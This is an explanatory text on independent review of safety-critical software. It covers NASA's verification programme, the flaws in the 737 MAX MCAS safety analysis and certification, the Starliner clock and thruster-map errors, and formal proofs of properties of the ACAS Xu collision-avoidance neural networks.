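A reviewer can have one kind of independence without the others. A consultant who knows the field well but whose contract the project manager can cancel has only technical independence. A government office with its own budget and legal powers has managerial and financial independence, but it may never form its own view of the system if it has few specialists and sees only what the developer sends.

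NASA has a separate programme for independent verification and validation, based in West Virginia. NASA requires this review for its top category of projects, for second-category projects whose payloads have either of the two strictest risk ratings, and for any others that its chief of safety selects. The reviewers cannot check all the code in a large mission, so they first assess its risks and rank what the software has to do (NASA). On a Mars lander, engine shutdown would rank far above image compression. They then ask whether the software does what it should, whether it does anything it shouldn't, and how it responds when something goes wrong. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) sets out a common procedure for these reviews.

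NASA pays for the programme centrally, so a project manager cannot save money by cutting the review, though NASA's leadership and Congress still can. In a 1993 assessment of Space Shuttle software, the National Academies warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to reduce independent review when they should be expanding it.

The same pressures exist now. In February 2026, NASA published a warning from its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel that the agency's biggest challenges come from connected problems with its workforce, budgets, purchasing and technical authority. NASA's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found in *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* that staff shortages could further weaken oversight of commercial crew flights. The verification programme has to compete for the same money and engineers,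 although neither warning is about that programme.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. The engines made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors.

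MCAS was a function in the flight control computer that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface to which the elevator is hinged. Pilots normally use the stabilizer for trim, setting it so that the aircraft holds its course without constant pressure on the control column. The column moves the elevator, which is smaller than the stabilizer, so if the stabilizer moves far enough, pulling the column back can no longer raise the nose.

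MCAS activated when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. Above a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses lift. The 737 MAX measures the angle of attack with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that vane was damaged or badly calibrated, its reading could be too high and trigger MCAS in normal flight.

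Most of what is publicly known about the approval of MCAS comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Christopher Hart, a former accident investigator, led the review team, which had 28 other members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The FAA members had not worked on the approval of the 737 MAX.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. Test flights showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to that case. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the largest movement that MCAS could command at a time from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The first version had also required a high g-force, the extra load felt in a tight turn. Boeing dropped this condition because an aircraft can stall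 at low speed without it. With the condition gone, a faulty vane alone could trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

The safety assessment did not cover these changes. Boeing had analysed revision C of the requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. It added the low-speed values in revision D, and the FAA approved the aircraft with revision E. The review team found no documented safety analysis of MCAS for either later revision. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed values therefore didn't need a new assessment. A movement of a given size does have more effect at high speed, but the movement had become four times as large, so that was no longer a reasonable guess.

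### Why one sensor was allowed

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in the extreme manoeuvres for which it had first designed the function. Both ratings are below "catastrophic", the highest. US rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out Boeing's design, in which one faulty angle-of-attack vane could activate MCAS.

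To meet the limit for a hazardous failure, about $10^{-7}$ per flight hour, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by the chance, which it took as one in a thousand, that the aircraft was in that extreme part of its range at the time:

$$10^{-4}\times10^{-3}=10^{-7}.$$

With this discount, one failure in 10,000 hours was good enough. The team objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure comes from guidance meant for choosing test flights, not for calculating failure rates. The discount also makes sense only if the failure does little harm in the rest of the aircraft's range, and 2.5 degrees of movement meant that was no longer safe to assume.

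The lower ratings depended on pilots reacting quickly. Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move by

$$0.27\times4\approx1.1\ \text{degrees},$$

which the pilot could easily overcome. After eight seconds the figure is 2.2 degrees, and after a little more than nine MCAS reaches its full 2.5.

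The four-second figure comes from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. The team found no studies to support the figure for anyone else. In a NASA experiment, working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. On the 737 MAX, a faulty vane also set off other warnings, such as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing's analysis did not adequately consider how these warnings would distract the crew from the moving stabilizer.

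Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches if the vane still showed a high angle. Boeing concluded that several false activations were no worse than one because it assumed the crew would fully correct each before the next. With the flaps up, the switches moved the stabilizer at only 0.2 degrees per second, so a pilot needed 12.5 seconds to undo the 2.5 degrees that MCAS moved it in nine. A pilot who trimmed back for ten seconds each time would undo only 2 degrees, and after five activations the uncorrected movement would equal another full MCAS activation. The captain of the Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 trimmed against MCAS more than 20 times.

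Boeing had an analysis of combined failures that might have revealed the danger. For the angle-of-attack vanes, it covered only the worst case, in which one vane fails completely and the other gives a wrong reading. Because this case was already rated catastrophic, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But the worst case is usually rare. If each vane gives a wrong reading once in 100,000 hours, and the two fail independently, both are wrong in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. A wrong reading from one particular vane is 100,000 times as common, and MCAS had made it far more dangerous.

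### Tests that the software passed

The software did what Boeing had specified. In these invented tests, MCAS reads the left vane and has to act above 14 degrees:

| Left vane | Right vane | What the requirements ask for | What the software does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 3° | nothing | nothing | pass |
| 16° | 16° | push the nose down | pushes the nose down | pass |
| 24° | 3° | push the nose down | pushes the nose down | pass |

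The third row resembles the Lion Air flight, on which the two vanes differed by about 21 degrees. A tester working from the requirements would have to mark it as a pass, because the requirements do not mention the right vane. More likely, nobody would write that test. The error was in the requirements, so finding it required validation as well as verification, and meeting DO-178C's code coverage targets could not expose it.

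The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that tests based on requirements may miss a failure that spreads from one system to another. It recommended adding tests in which the pilot does not do what the designers assumed, for instance by failing to trim the aircraft. Such tests also need a realistic cockpit. When the team tried Boeing's engineering simulator, it found that the hand wheel for moving the stabilizer did not get harder to turn, as it does in the aircraft, so a pilot in the simulator could have underestimated how difficult it is to recover at high speed.

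A required flight test had a similar gap. Boeing had to show that the aircraft remained controllable after three seconds of unwanted trim. It used the pilots' trim rate of 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees of trim, instead of the MCAS rate, which would have given 0.81 degrees.

### Review by Boeing's own staff

US law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees decide whether a part of the aircraft meets the regulations, although the company pays them and manages their careers. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's organisation for this work. The FAA office that supervised them had a staff of 45, including 24 engineers, and had to cover the 747, 767, 777 and 787 as well as the 737.

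At the start of the 737 MAX project, the FAA let Boeing accept about 40% of the certification plans, which lay out how the company will show that each part of the design meets the rules. The FAA later delegated more, including the safety documents related to MCAS, which it had first kept for itself.

The FAA knew something about MCAS, but its staff would have struggled to understand the system from the documents. Because the 737 MAX was legally a modified version of an existing aircraft, many of its documents were revisions of older ones, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them. Some plans and assessments never mentioned that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis only when it was about to authorise its own test flights, too late to influence the design. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual in early 2016, around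 the time of revision D, so the FAA group that decided on pilot training had incomplete knowledge of the system.

The review team also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA. Boeing's procedures required these employees to try to settle any problem inside the company first. They could contact the FAA directly only to clarify one of its documented methods, and had to hand in a summary of the conversation afterwards.

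The team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer MCAS. This is plausible, since a specialist who saw the tail being used in a new way would have had reason to ask for a separate analysis. But it depends on what the specialist would have received. An FAA engineer given the old safety assessment would have reviewed the high-speed version, which moved the tail only slightly, and might have approved it. Keeping the review inside the FAA would not have been enough without a rule that the developer must update the safety assessment whenever the function changes.

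### How the corrected logic handles disagreement

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after a second crash, in Ethiopia, and let it fly again in November 2020. In its preliminary review of Boeing's changes, the FAA listed the reliance on a single vane and the repeated MCAS commands among the safety issues. It also set up an independent Technical Advisory Board of experts in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to evaluate the new design.

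In simplified form, the corrected logic works like this:

```
every cycle, with the flaps up:
    if the vanes differ by more than 5.5 degrees then
        failed := true        (for the rest of the flight)
    if angle is too high and ready and not failed then
        push the nose down, within a fixed limit
        ready := false
    if angle is back to normal then
        ready := true
```

On the Lion Air flight, the vanes differed by 21 degrees, so this logic would have turned MCAS off and alerted the pilots. If a single vane drifts by less than 5.5 degrees, MCAS may still act wrongly, but only once, because the angle must return to normal before MCAS can act again. The limit keeps any movement small enough for the pilots to overcome with the control column alone.

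With two angle-of-attack vanes, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one. Le Lann's rule requires a third vane for a majority vote, but two are enough here because MCAS can shut off when they disagree. In a short simulator session, the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted nothing unsafe about tight high-speed turns without MCAS. Schiaparelli could not shut off its radar in the same way, because it needed the radar to land.

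Comparing the vanes does not help if both are wrong by the same amount, for example because both have frozen in place. The fixed limit and the single activation still offer some protection.

### Starliner's clock and thruster map

Boeing built Starliner under a NASA contract to carry astronauts to the space station. On 20 December 2019, an Atlas V rocket launched it without a crew. The capsule set its mission clock from the rocket, and many of its manoeuvres depended on that clock. The rocket sets the correct time during the terminal count, the final part of the countdown. Starliner read the time before the terminal count began, so its clock was about 11 hours wrong.

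After separating from the rocket, Starliner behaved as if it were at a different point in the mission and did not fire its engines to enter the planned orbit. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), the error led to excessive thruster firings, which used up much of the propellant, and ten thrusters failed. The capsule could no longer reach the station and landed in New Mexico two days after launch.

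The rocket sent the time correctly, in the expected format and unit, but Starliner read it before it was valid for setting the capsule's clock. An interface specification could have prevented the error by stating that the time is valid only once the terminal count has begun, provided that somebody tested the capsule against that requirement. A plausibility check would have been another safeguard, because Starliner separated from the rocket about 15 minutes after lift-off, when a clock that was 11 hours off was obviously wrong.

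While the capsule was in orbit, Boeing and NASA reviewed the software that would control the rest of the flight and found a second error. Before landing, the crew capsule separates from the service module, which holds most of the thrusters. The service module then fires some of them to move away. A controller on the module uses a map to determine which valves to open for each command, and the map for this phase was wrong. A command to move away could have fired the wrong thrusters and pushed the module back into the capsule. Engineers corrected the software before the separation, which succeeded.

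This was an interface error too. One program requested a thruster, and the controller understood the request as a different one.

### Tests in segments and with a stand-in

John Mulholland, Boeing's Starliner programme manager, explained to reporters in February 2020 how testing had missed both errors. A complete test from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, so his team had divided the mission into segments and tested them separately. The joint test with the rocket's software ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. If it had continued to the first engine burn, the team would have seen Starliner miss it.

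Dividing the mission was not unreasonable. Short tests are easier to repeat, and engineers can try more faults in each phase. But every segment after the first needs a starting state, which includes a value for the clock. If the testers enter the correct time, they remove the error from the test, much as the engineers on Mars Polar Lander hid a timer problem by sending commands during setup. A segmented test therefore needs a check that the state at the end of one segment matches the state at the start of the next:

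| Segment | Clock at the start | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown to separation | set by the rocket | about 11 hours wrong |
| Separation to docking | correct, because testers enter it | correct |

Each segment can pass on its own, but the clock values in the two middle cells don't match. Comparing them would take a few seconds.

Boeing missed the second error in testing because the real controller for the service module's thrusters was in use for an engine test elsewhere. Boeing instead tested the separation software with an emulator, a program that imitates the controller, but the emulator did not reproduce the valve map that would be used in flight. Emulators are often necessary, but engineers have to compare them with the real part before relying on them.

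### What the review recommended

In 2020, NASA announced that a joint NASA and Boeing review team had identified 61 corrective actions for the two software errors. Boeing was to correct the code, strengthen its reviews and training, and recheck the software whenever the hardware design changed. It also had to run more realistic tests of all flight phases, including end-to-end tests with emulators similar enough to the flight hardware to reveal such errors. By July 2020, after the team had also studied a communication problem, the list had grown to 80 recommendations, 21 of them about testing and simulation.

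NASA also reviewed its own role. It decided to place staff with Boeing's software team, audit the test scripts and identify the authoritative document for the data at each interface. It also promised to improve its independent verification and validation. NASA therefore already had a programme for this kind of review when Starliner first flew, but the programme had not caught either error.

The Starliner team was less independent than the one for the 737 MAX, since Boeing was reviewing its own errors and NASA was a customer that wanted the capsule to fly. Its software recommendations still look sound, but its search for causes in the rest of the spacecraft was weaker. Aerospace America quotes a later criticism that the investigations of Starliner's early flights did not get to the root causes or act on them sufficiently.

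### What NASA found about its oversight in 2026

Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the station, the fault logic shut down five thrusters, and for a time the crew could not fully control the capsule's position and orientation. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters and Starliner docked, but NASA brought it back empty and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

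A NASA-commissioned investigation team published its findings in February 2026. Starliner's thruster failures were mainly a hardware problem, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that engineers had still not found their root cause. The team's criticism of the oversight also applies to software. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the team's finding that NASA's "hands-off contract approach" limited how much the agency knew about Starliner's development. NASA was buying a transport service, and Boeing owned the design. Boeing relied on subcontractors without supervising them enough.

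The same investigation found that NASA's Commercial Crew Program put the success of its suppliers ahead of technical rigour. It also found that decision-making powers were unclear and that staff saw leaders as dismissive of dissent. When NASA released the findings, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency had let its wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts influence engineering decisions. In IEEE 1012's terms, the programme lacked managerial independence, even though it belonged to the customer and not to Boeing, because it needed the spacecraft it was judging.

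According to one of the findings, Starliner's propulsion system could not take the spacecraft out of orbit after two failures, although it was supposed to. This design error had existed since early development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch.

In June 2026, NASA OIG added that the agency had at first been overconfident in Boeing because of the company's long experience in spaceflight and its use of components that had already flown. The same reasoning kept Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5. NASA also had a limited contractual right to data from Boeing's flight simulator training but did not exercise that right, so it did not fully analyse the failures that occurred there. NASA then took 21 months to classify the crewed flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, partly because its rules were ambiguous.

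### The case for and against delegation

The FAA and NASA both relied on the manufacturer for much of the checking. The strongest reason to do this is that the manufacturer has the people who understand the system. A modern airliner needs thousands of technical judgements, and a government office that tried to make them all would have to hire a large part of the industry's specialists. Most aviation authorities delegate, and members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that the extent of delegation need not endanger safety if the regulator stays involved and supervises it properly. In his covering letter, Hart also cites the record of the aviation system as a whole, with one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

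That record is good evidence that delegation can work, but it mostly comes from aircraft with simpler systems and older, better-tested assumptions. It is weaker evidence that delegation can work for a new function that can push the nose down without a command from the pilot.

One argument against delegation concerns incentives, since an employee who finds a serious problem late in a project may delay an aircraft on which the employer's income depends. A regulator that delegates for years may also lose the knowledge it needs to supervise. The team found that some FAA engineers had limited experience of key technical parts of the 737 MAX, and some offices may have had too few people to realistically keep a task in-house.

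These reviewers had different strengths and weaknesses:

| Reviewer | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's independent verification programme | strong | strong | separate from the project, but not from NASA |
| Boeing staff acting for the FAA | deep knowledge, close to the designers | weak | none |
| The FAA's Boeing office | weak for MCAS | strong | strong |
| NASA's Commercial Crew Program | limited by the contract | mixed, because it wanted Starliner to fly | separate from Boeing |

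A sensible division would delegate routine findings and leave the regulator to assess anything new, anything that can take control from the pilot, and the assumptions behind the hazard ratings. Congress moved in this direction in December 2020 with a law that restricts delegation for critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. This division depends on someone recognising what is new. If the developer makes that judgement, the regulator may never see the function it most needs to examine. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker already had a version of it.

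### Does independent review pay?

A review pays for itself if

$$p\,L>c,$$

where $c$ is its cost, $L$ the loss from an error and $p$ the chance that the review catches an error that would otherwise cause this loss. Boeing set aside 410 million dollars for the possible repeat of Starliner's first flight. If a full-length test and a few days with the real thruster controller had cost 5 million, a chance of a little over 1% would have justified them. For the 737 MAX the loss was far greater, and it included 346 lives.

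This calculation is biased because it starts from cases with an error. On a project without a serious error, an outside review costs money and prevents no loss. A fair estimate would also have to account for how many of the errors found by outside reviewers the developer's later tests would have caught anyway, which nobody can observe directly.

There is good evidence that fresh reviewers find errors. Reviewers who checked Starliner's software during its first flight found the thruster map error in less than two days, after Boeing's test programme had missed it, though they had a strong reason to look because the clock had just failed. NASA reports that new tools and new perspectives revealed problems its best engineers had missed in the software of the Space Shuttle and the space station.

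There is much less evidence that reviewers find errors early, when they are easier to correct. NASA's problems with the Shuttle and the station came to light well into operations. The FAA received the hazard analysis for MCAS too late to change the design, and Starliner's missing fault tolerance went unnoticed for years. NASA gives early discovery of high-risk errors as a reason for independent verification, but this is an aim, not a measured result. Part of the delay seems to occur because reviewers get access late. They could question MCAS's reliance on a single vane if they saw the requirements before anyone wrote code, but once the aircraft was finished they would have to argue for a redesign.

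*NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (2026), by Elizabeth Howell, lists six recommendations the auditor made that year, including one to give NASA access to the companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes. NASA agreed to all six. Starliner's next flight will carry cargo and no crew.

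## Proving properties of a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

Anyone who compared the requirements for MCAS with its safety assessment could have seen that they no longer matched. Reviewers can't check a neural network by reading it in the same way, because all they have is a table of weights. But if the network is small enough, a computer can prove that it has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Researchers often use ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, to develop and compare these proofs.

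### From a table to 45 networks

Large airliners carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. ACAS X is its intended successor, and ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turns. About once a second, ACAS Xu takes in seven numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are too close in height, and the previous advisory. It then selects one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" (COC) means no turn is needed. The other four advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), to the left or right.

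The designers calculated the advisories in advance. They modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each advisory can lead to several next situations with known probabilities. A computer then scored each advisory on its average outcome, counting both collisions and needless alerts, and stored the scores in a table. In the version described here, the lowest score is best. In an invented example with an intruder straight ahead, COC scores 180, the weak turns 70 and 75, and the strong turns 20 and 24, so the aircraft would make the strong turn that scores 20.

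The ACAS Xu table is too large for the computers on board. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the raw results take up hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned the table by a factor of about 180, it took up over 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

Engineers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft are too close in height. Each network has five inputs for the remaining numbers, six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs for the scores. The number of adjustable values in one network is

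$$(5\times50+50)+5\,(50\times50+50)+(50\times5+5)=13{,}305.$$

At four bytes each, all 45 networks need about 2.4 megabytes.

An engineer could check a finite table entry by entry, but a network also gives scores for inputs between the entries, and any of those scores could be wrong. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had gone wrong, the $3/p$ rule would only support a failure rate below about one in 500,000, and only if the simulated encounters resembled real ones.

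### A safety property as a formula

One property that Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises COC when an intruder is directly ahead. To make this precise, an engineer has to choose a range for each of the five inputs, such as the distances and directions that count as "directly ahead". Together the ranges form a box $D$ of possible inputs. If $y_{\mathrm{COC}}$, $y_{\mathrm{WL}}$, $y_{\mathrm{WR}}$, $y_{\mathrm{SL}}$ and $y_{\mathrm{SR}}$ are the scores for COC and the weak and strong turns to the left and right, the property is

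$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad y_{\mathrm{COC}}(x) > \min\bigl(y_{\mathrm{WL}}(x),\,y_{\mathrm{WR}}(x),\,y_{\mathrm{SL}}(x),\,y_{\mathrm{SR}}(x)\bigr).$$

At least one turn must always have a better score than COC.

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, searches for an input in $D$ for which COC's score is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. Any such input is a counterexample, which anybody can confirm by running the network on it. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

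The property does not require the turn to be a good one, so a network that always turned towards the intruder would satisfy it. Similarly, a lander that never stopped its engines would satisfy the first rule for Mars Polar Lander. Engineers need several properties, and they have to come up with each one themselves.

### A proof for two neurons

The networks consist of neurons that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit). ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

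$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z).$$

A network with two such neurons is enough to show how a proof works. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1).$$

The property to prove is that $y$ is never more than 1.5.

Interval arithmetic could have found the overflow on Ariane 5, but it is too imprecise here. The differences $x_1-x_2$ and $x_2-x_1$ both lie between −1 and 1, so the method bounds each neuron's output between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0 and 2. It doesn't account for both neurons using the same inputs. If $x_1-x_2$ is positive, then $x_2-x_1$ is negative, so the neurons can never both output 1.

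The remedy is to split the problem into two cases:

| Case | First neuron's sum | First neuron's output | Second neuron's sum | Second neuron's output | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no split | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_1\ge x_2$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| $x_2\ge x_1$ | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Every input belongs to at least one of the two cases, and $y$ is at most 1 in both. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

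Splitting can also disprove a property. Suppose the limit were 0.9 instead of 1.5. In the case $x_1\ge x_2$, the output is $x_1-x_2$, which is largest when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. This input gives $y=1$, which exceeds 0.9, so it is a counterexample.

Splitting turns the problem into simple linear problems. Once each neuron is known to be active (its sum is positive and passes through) or inactive (its output is zero), the whole network is a linear formula. Standard methods can find the largest value of a linear formula over a box, even with thousands of variables.

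### Why splitting grows exponentially

Each ReLU neuron can double the number of cases. Two neurons have up to four combinations of active and inactive, ten have 1,024, and $n$ neurons have $2^n$. One ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so the number of combinations is

$$2^{300}\approx 2\times10^{90}.$$

Each of the network's 300 ReLU units can be active or inactive, so the number of cases to check doubles with every unit and reaches $2^{300}$. A computer that checked a billion cases a second would need about $6\times10^{73}$ years to check them all. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the main limit on general-purpose solvers for logic and arithmetic.

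No method is likely to avoid the growth in every case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is one of a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Part of the reason is that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve those puzzles quickly.

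A verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Halving both input ranges of the two-neuron network gives four squares, and interval arithmetic shows that $y$ is at most 1 in each. This works well for networks with few inputs. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image gives $2^{3072}$.

### Reluplex and the first ACAS Xu proofs

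In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier that delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. Simplex starts with trial values and repairs violated limits one at a time.

Reluplex treats the sum that enters a neuron and the output that leaves it as two separate variables, and at first allows their values to be inconsistent. If the trial values give a neuron a sum of 0.5 and an output of 0, the program either raises the output to 0.5 or lowers the sum to 0. This may violate another equation, which the program then repairs. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after repairing that neuron five times.

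Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable as it searches. If it finds that a neuron's sum lies between 0.2 and 0.9, the neuron must be active and needs no split. The researchers often found that after the program had split on about 10% of the neurons, the narrower ranges determined whether each of the others was active.

They checked ten properties. These are the results for seven of them, with the total time for all the networks where the program reached an answer:

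| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, COC's score stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, COC never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never advises COC (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
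| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5.4 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | no answer | none |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advisory was weak left, the network advises COC or weak left | 1 | counterexample | 11 hours |

The single counterexample in the last row was a real error. The network disagreed with the table on that input, and the researchers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they sometimes continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong in this case, and discovering that was a form of validation.

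The researchers also tested local robustness, meaning whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. For one starting input, they proved in 6 seconds that no change of up to 0.01 in the network's inputs could change the advisory. The proof for changes of up to 0.1 took four hours, because more neurons can switch between active and inactive over a larger range of inputs.

Reluplex was a large advance for its time. It solved each of eight simpler tasks in at most 93 seconds, with a limit of four hours. Of five established solvers, the best solved three of the tasks, and two solved none.

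### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025, with 25 sets of test problems. In 2026, there were eleven teams and 30 sets.

Verification tools now routinely solve the ACAS Xu problems that took Reluplex days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 problems, each in at most 116 seconds. They proved the property in 139 and found counterexamples in 47. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since all three tools used graphics processors, but the methods have also changed.

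The best current verifiers replace each undecided neuron with straight lines that enclose its behaviour. If a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output never exceeds the line

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\le\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

In the two-neuron network, both sums lie between −1 and 1, so the bound on each neuron is $(z+1)/2$. Adding the two bounds gives

$$y\le\frac{(x_1-x_2)+1}{2}+\frac{(x_2-x_1)+1}{2}=1.$$

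Unlike a plain interval, a line retains the connection between a neuron and its inputs, so the inputs cancel out here and the proof needs no splits. In larger networks, the lines alone are usually too loose to decide whether the property holds. The verifier then splits a neuron or an input range and calculates new lines for each part, using a graphics processor to work on many parts at once.

The competition also shows how far the method now reaches:

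| Test problems | Adjustable values in a network | Inputs that vary | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Networks that generate road images and estimate the distance to a vehicle in them | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classification of small colour images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

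A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The road-image networks are the largest in the table, but only five input numbers vary, within small ranges. The image classifiers are much smaller but have far more inputs. The people who proposed the image-classifier problems had also removed the easiest ones, so the result of 160 solved out of 200 understates what a verifier could do on ordinary images. The winning tool solved 38 of 60 problems in another set that was designed to be hard. The largest network entered was an image classifier with 138 million adjustable values.

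Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. One set of test problems in the competition used two transformer image classifiers, which their proposers had deliberately made shallow and narrow. Each had only about 70,000 adjustable values, whereas language models can have many billions.

These results contradict the claim in *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) that exact methods become intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The claim is too broad, though exact methods still cannot solve some problems with small networks. The paper proposes statistical testing instead. Its tool makes random changes to an input, records the highest score among the wrong answers, and fits a bell curve to these scores to estimate how often a wrong answer would win. On the ACAS Xu networks, the estimates differed from exact counts by less than 1% and took under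 16 minutes instead of hours.

A statistical method can handle networks of any size and doesn't need access to the weights, so it could be useful where a proof is impossible. But it depends on the bell curve being correct far from the centre, where the rare failures are and where there are few samples to check it. For a target like one failure in a billion hours, such an estimate is much weaker evidence than a proof.

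### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues list eight tools that gave wrong or invalid answers in the main part of the 2026 competition. The winner gave one and another tool gave 94. One new entry gave 955, mainly because of a late error in the code that writes out counterexamples.

A false counterexample is easy to detect by running the network on it, but a false proof is more dangerous because the verifier reports only that it found no counterexample. Two sets of test problems are designed to catch false proofs. In one, the proposers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The other consists of logic puzzles with known answers, rewritten as networks. The organisers eventually want verifiers to write out their proofs so that a separate, simpler program can check each step.

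Independent checks of this kind are becoming more important because language models now write verifiers. Two researchers had Anthropic's coding assistant write Vibecheck, the tool that placed second in 2026, over two months. It isn't among the eight tools with wrong answers, which is encouraging, but a good competition result is test evidence and does not prove the verifier correct.

### From one advisory to a whole flight

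Even a correct proof about the network covers only one advisory at a time. A network that alternated between strong left and strong right every second while an intruder was directly ahead would satisfy the property above, because it would never advise COC. But the aircraft would turn 3 degrees left, then 3 degrees right, and after a minute it would still be heading for the intruder.

To rule this out, engineers need a closed-loop analysis that includes the movement of both aircraft. Let $R_0$ be the set of all starting situations, $f(s,a)$ the situation one second after advisory $a$ in situation $s$, and $N(s)$ the network's advisory. The possible situations after $k+1$ seconds are then

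$$R_{k+1}=\{\,f(s,N(s)) : s\in R_k\,\}.$$

If none of these sets contains a near collision during the whole encounter, no flight that starts in $R_0$ can end in one.

This is harder than checking a single advisory for two reasons. First, if $R_k$ contains situations with different advisories, the analysis must follow all of them, and each leads to a different network in the next second because the previous advisory selects the network. Second, the exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the program encloses each in a simpler shape. These enclosures grow from step to step, and after a minute they may include a collision that no real flight could reach, in which case the analysis is inconclusive.

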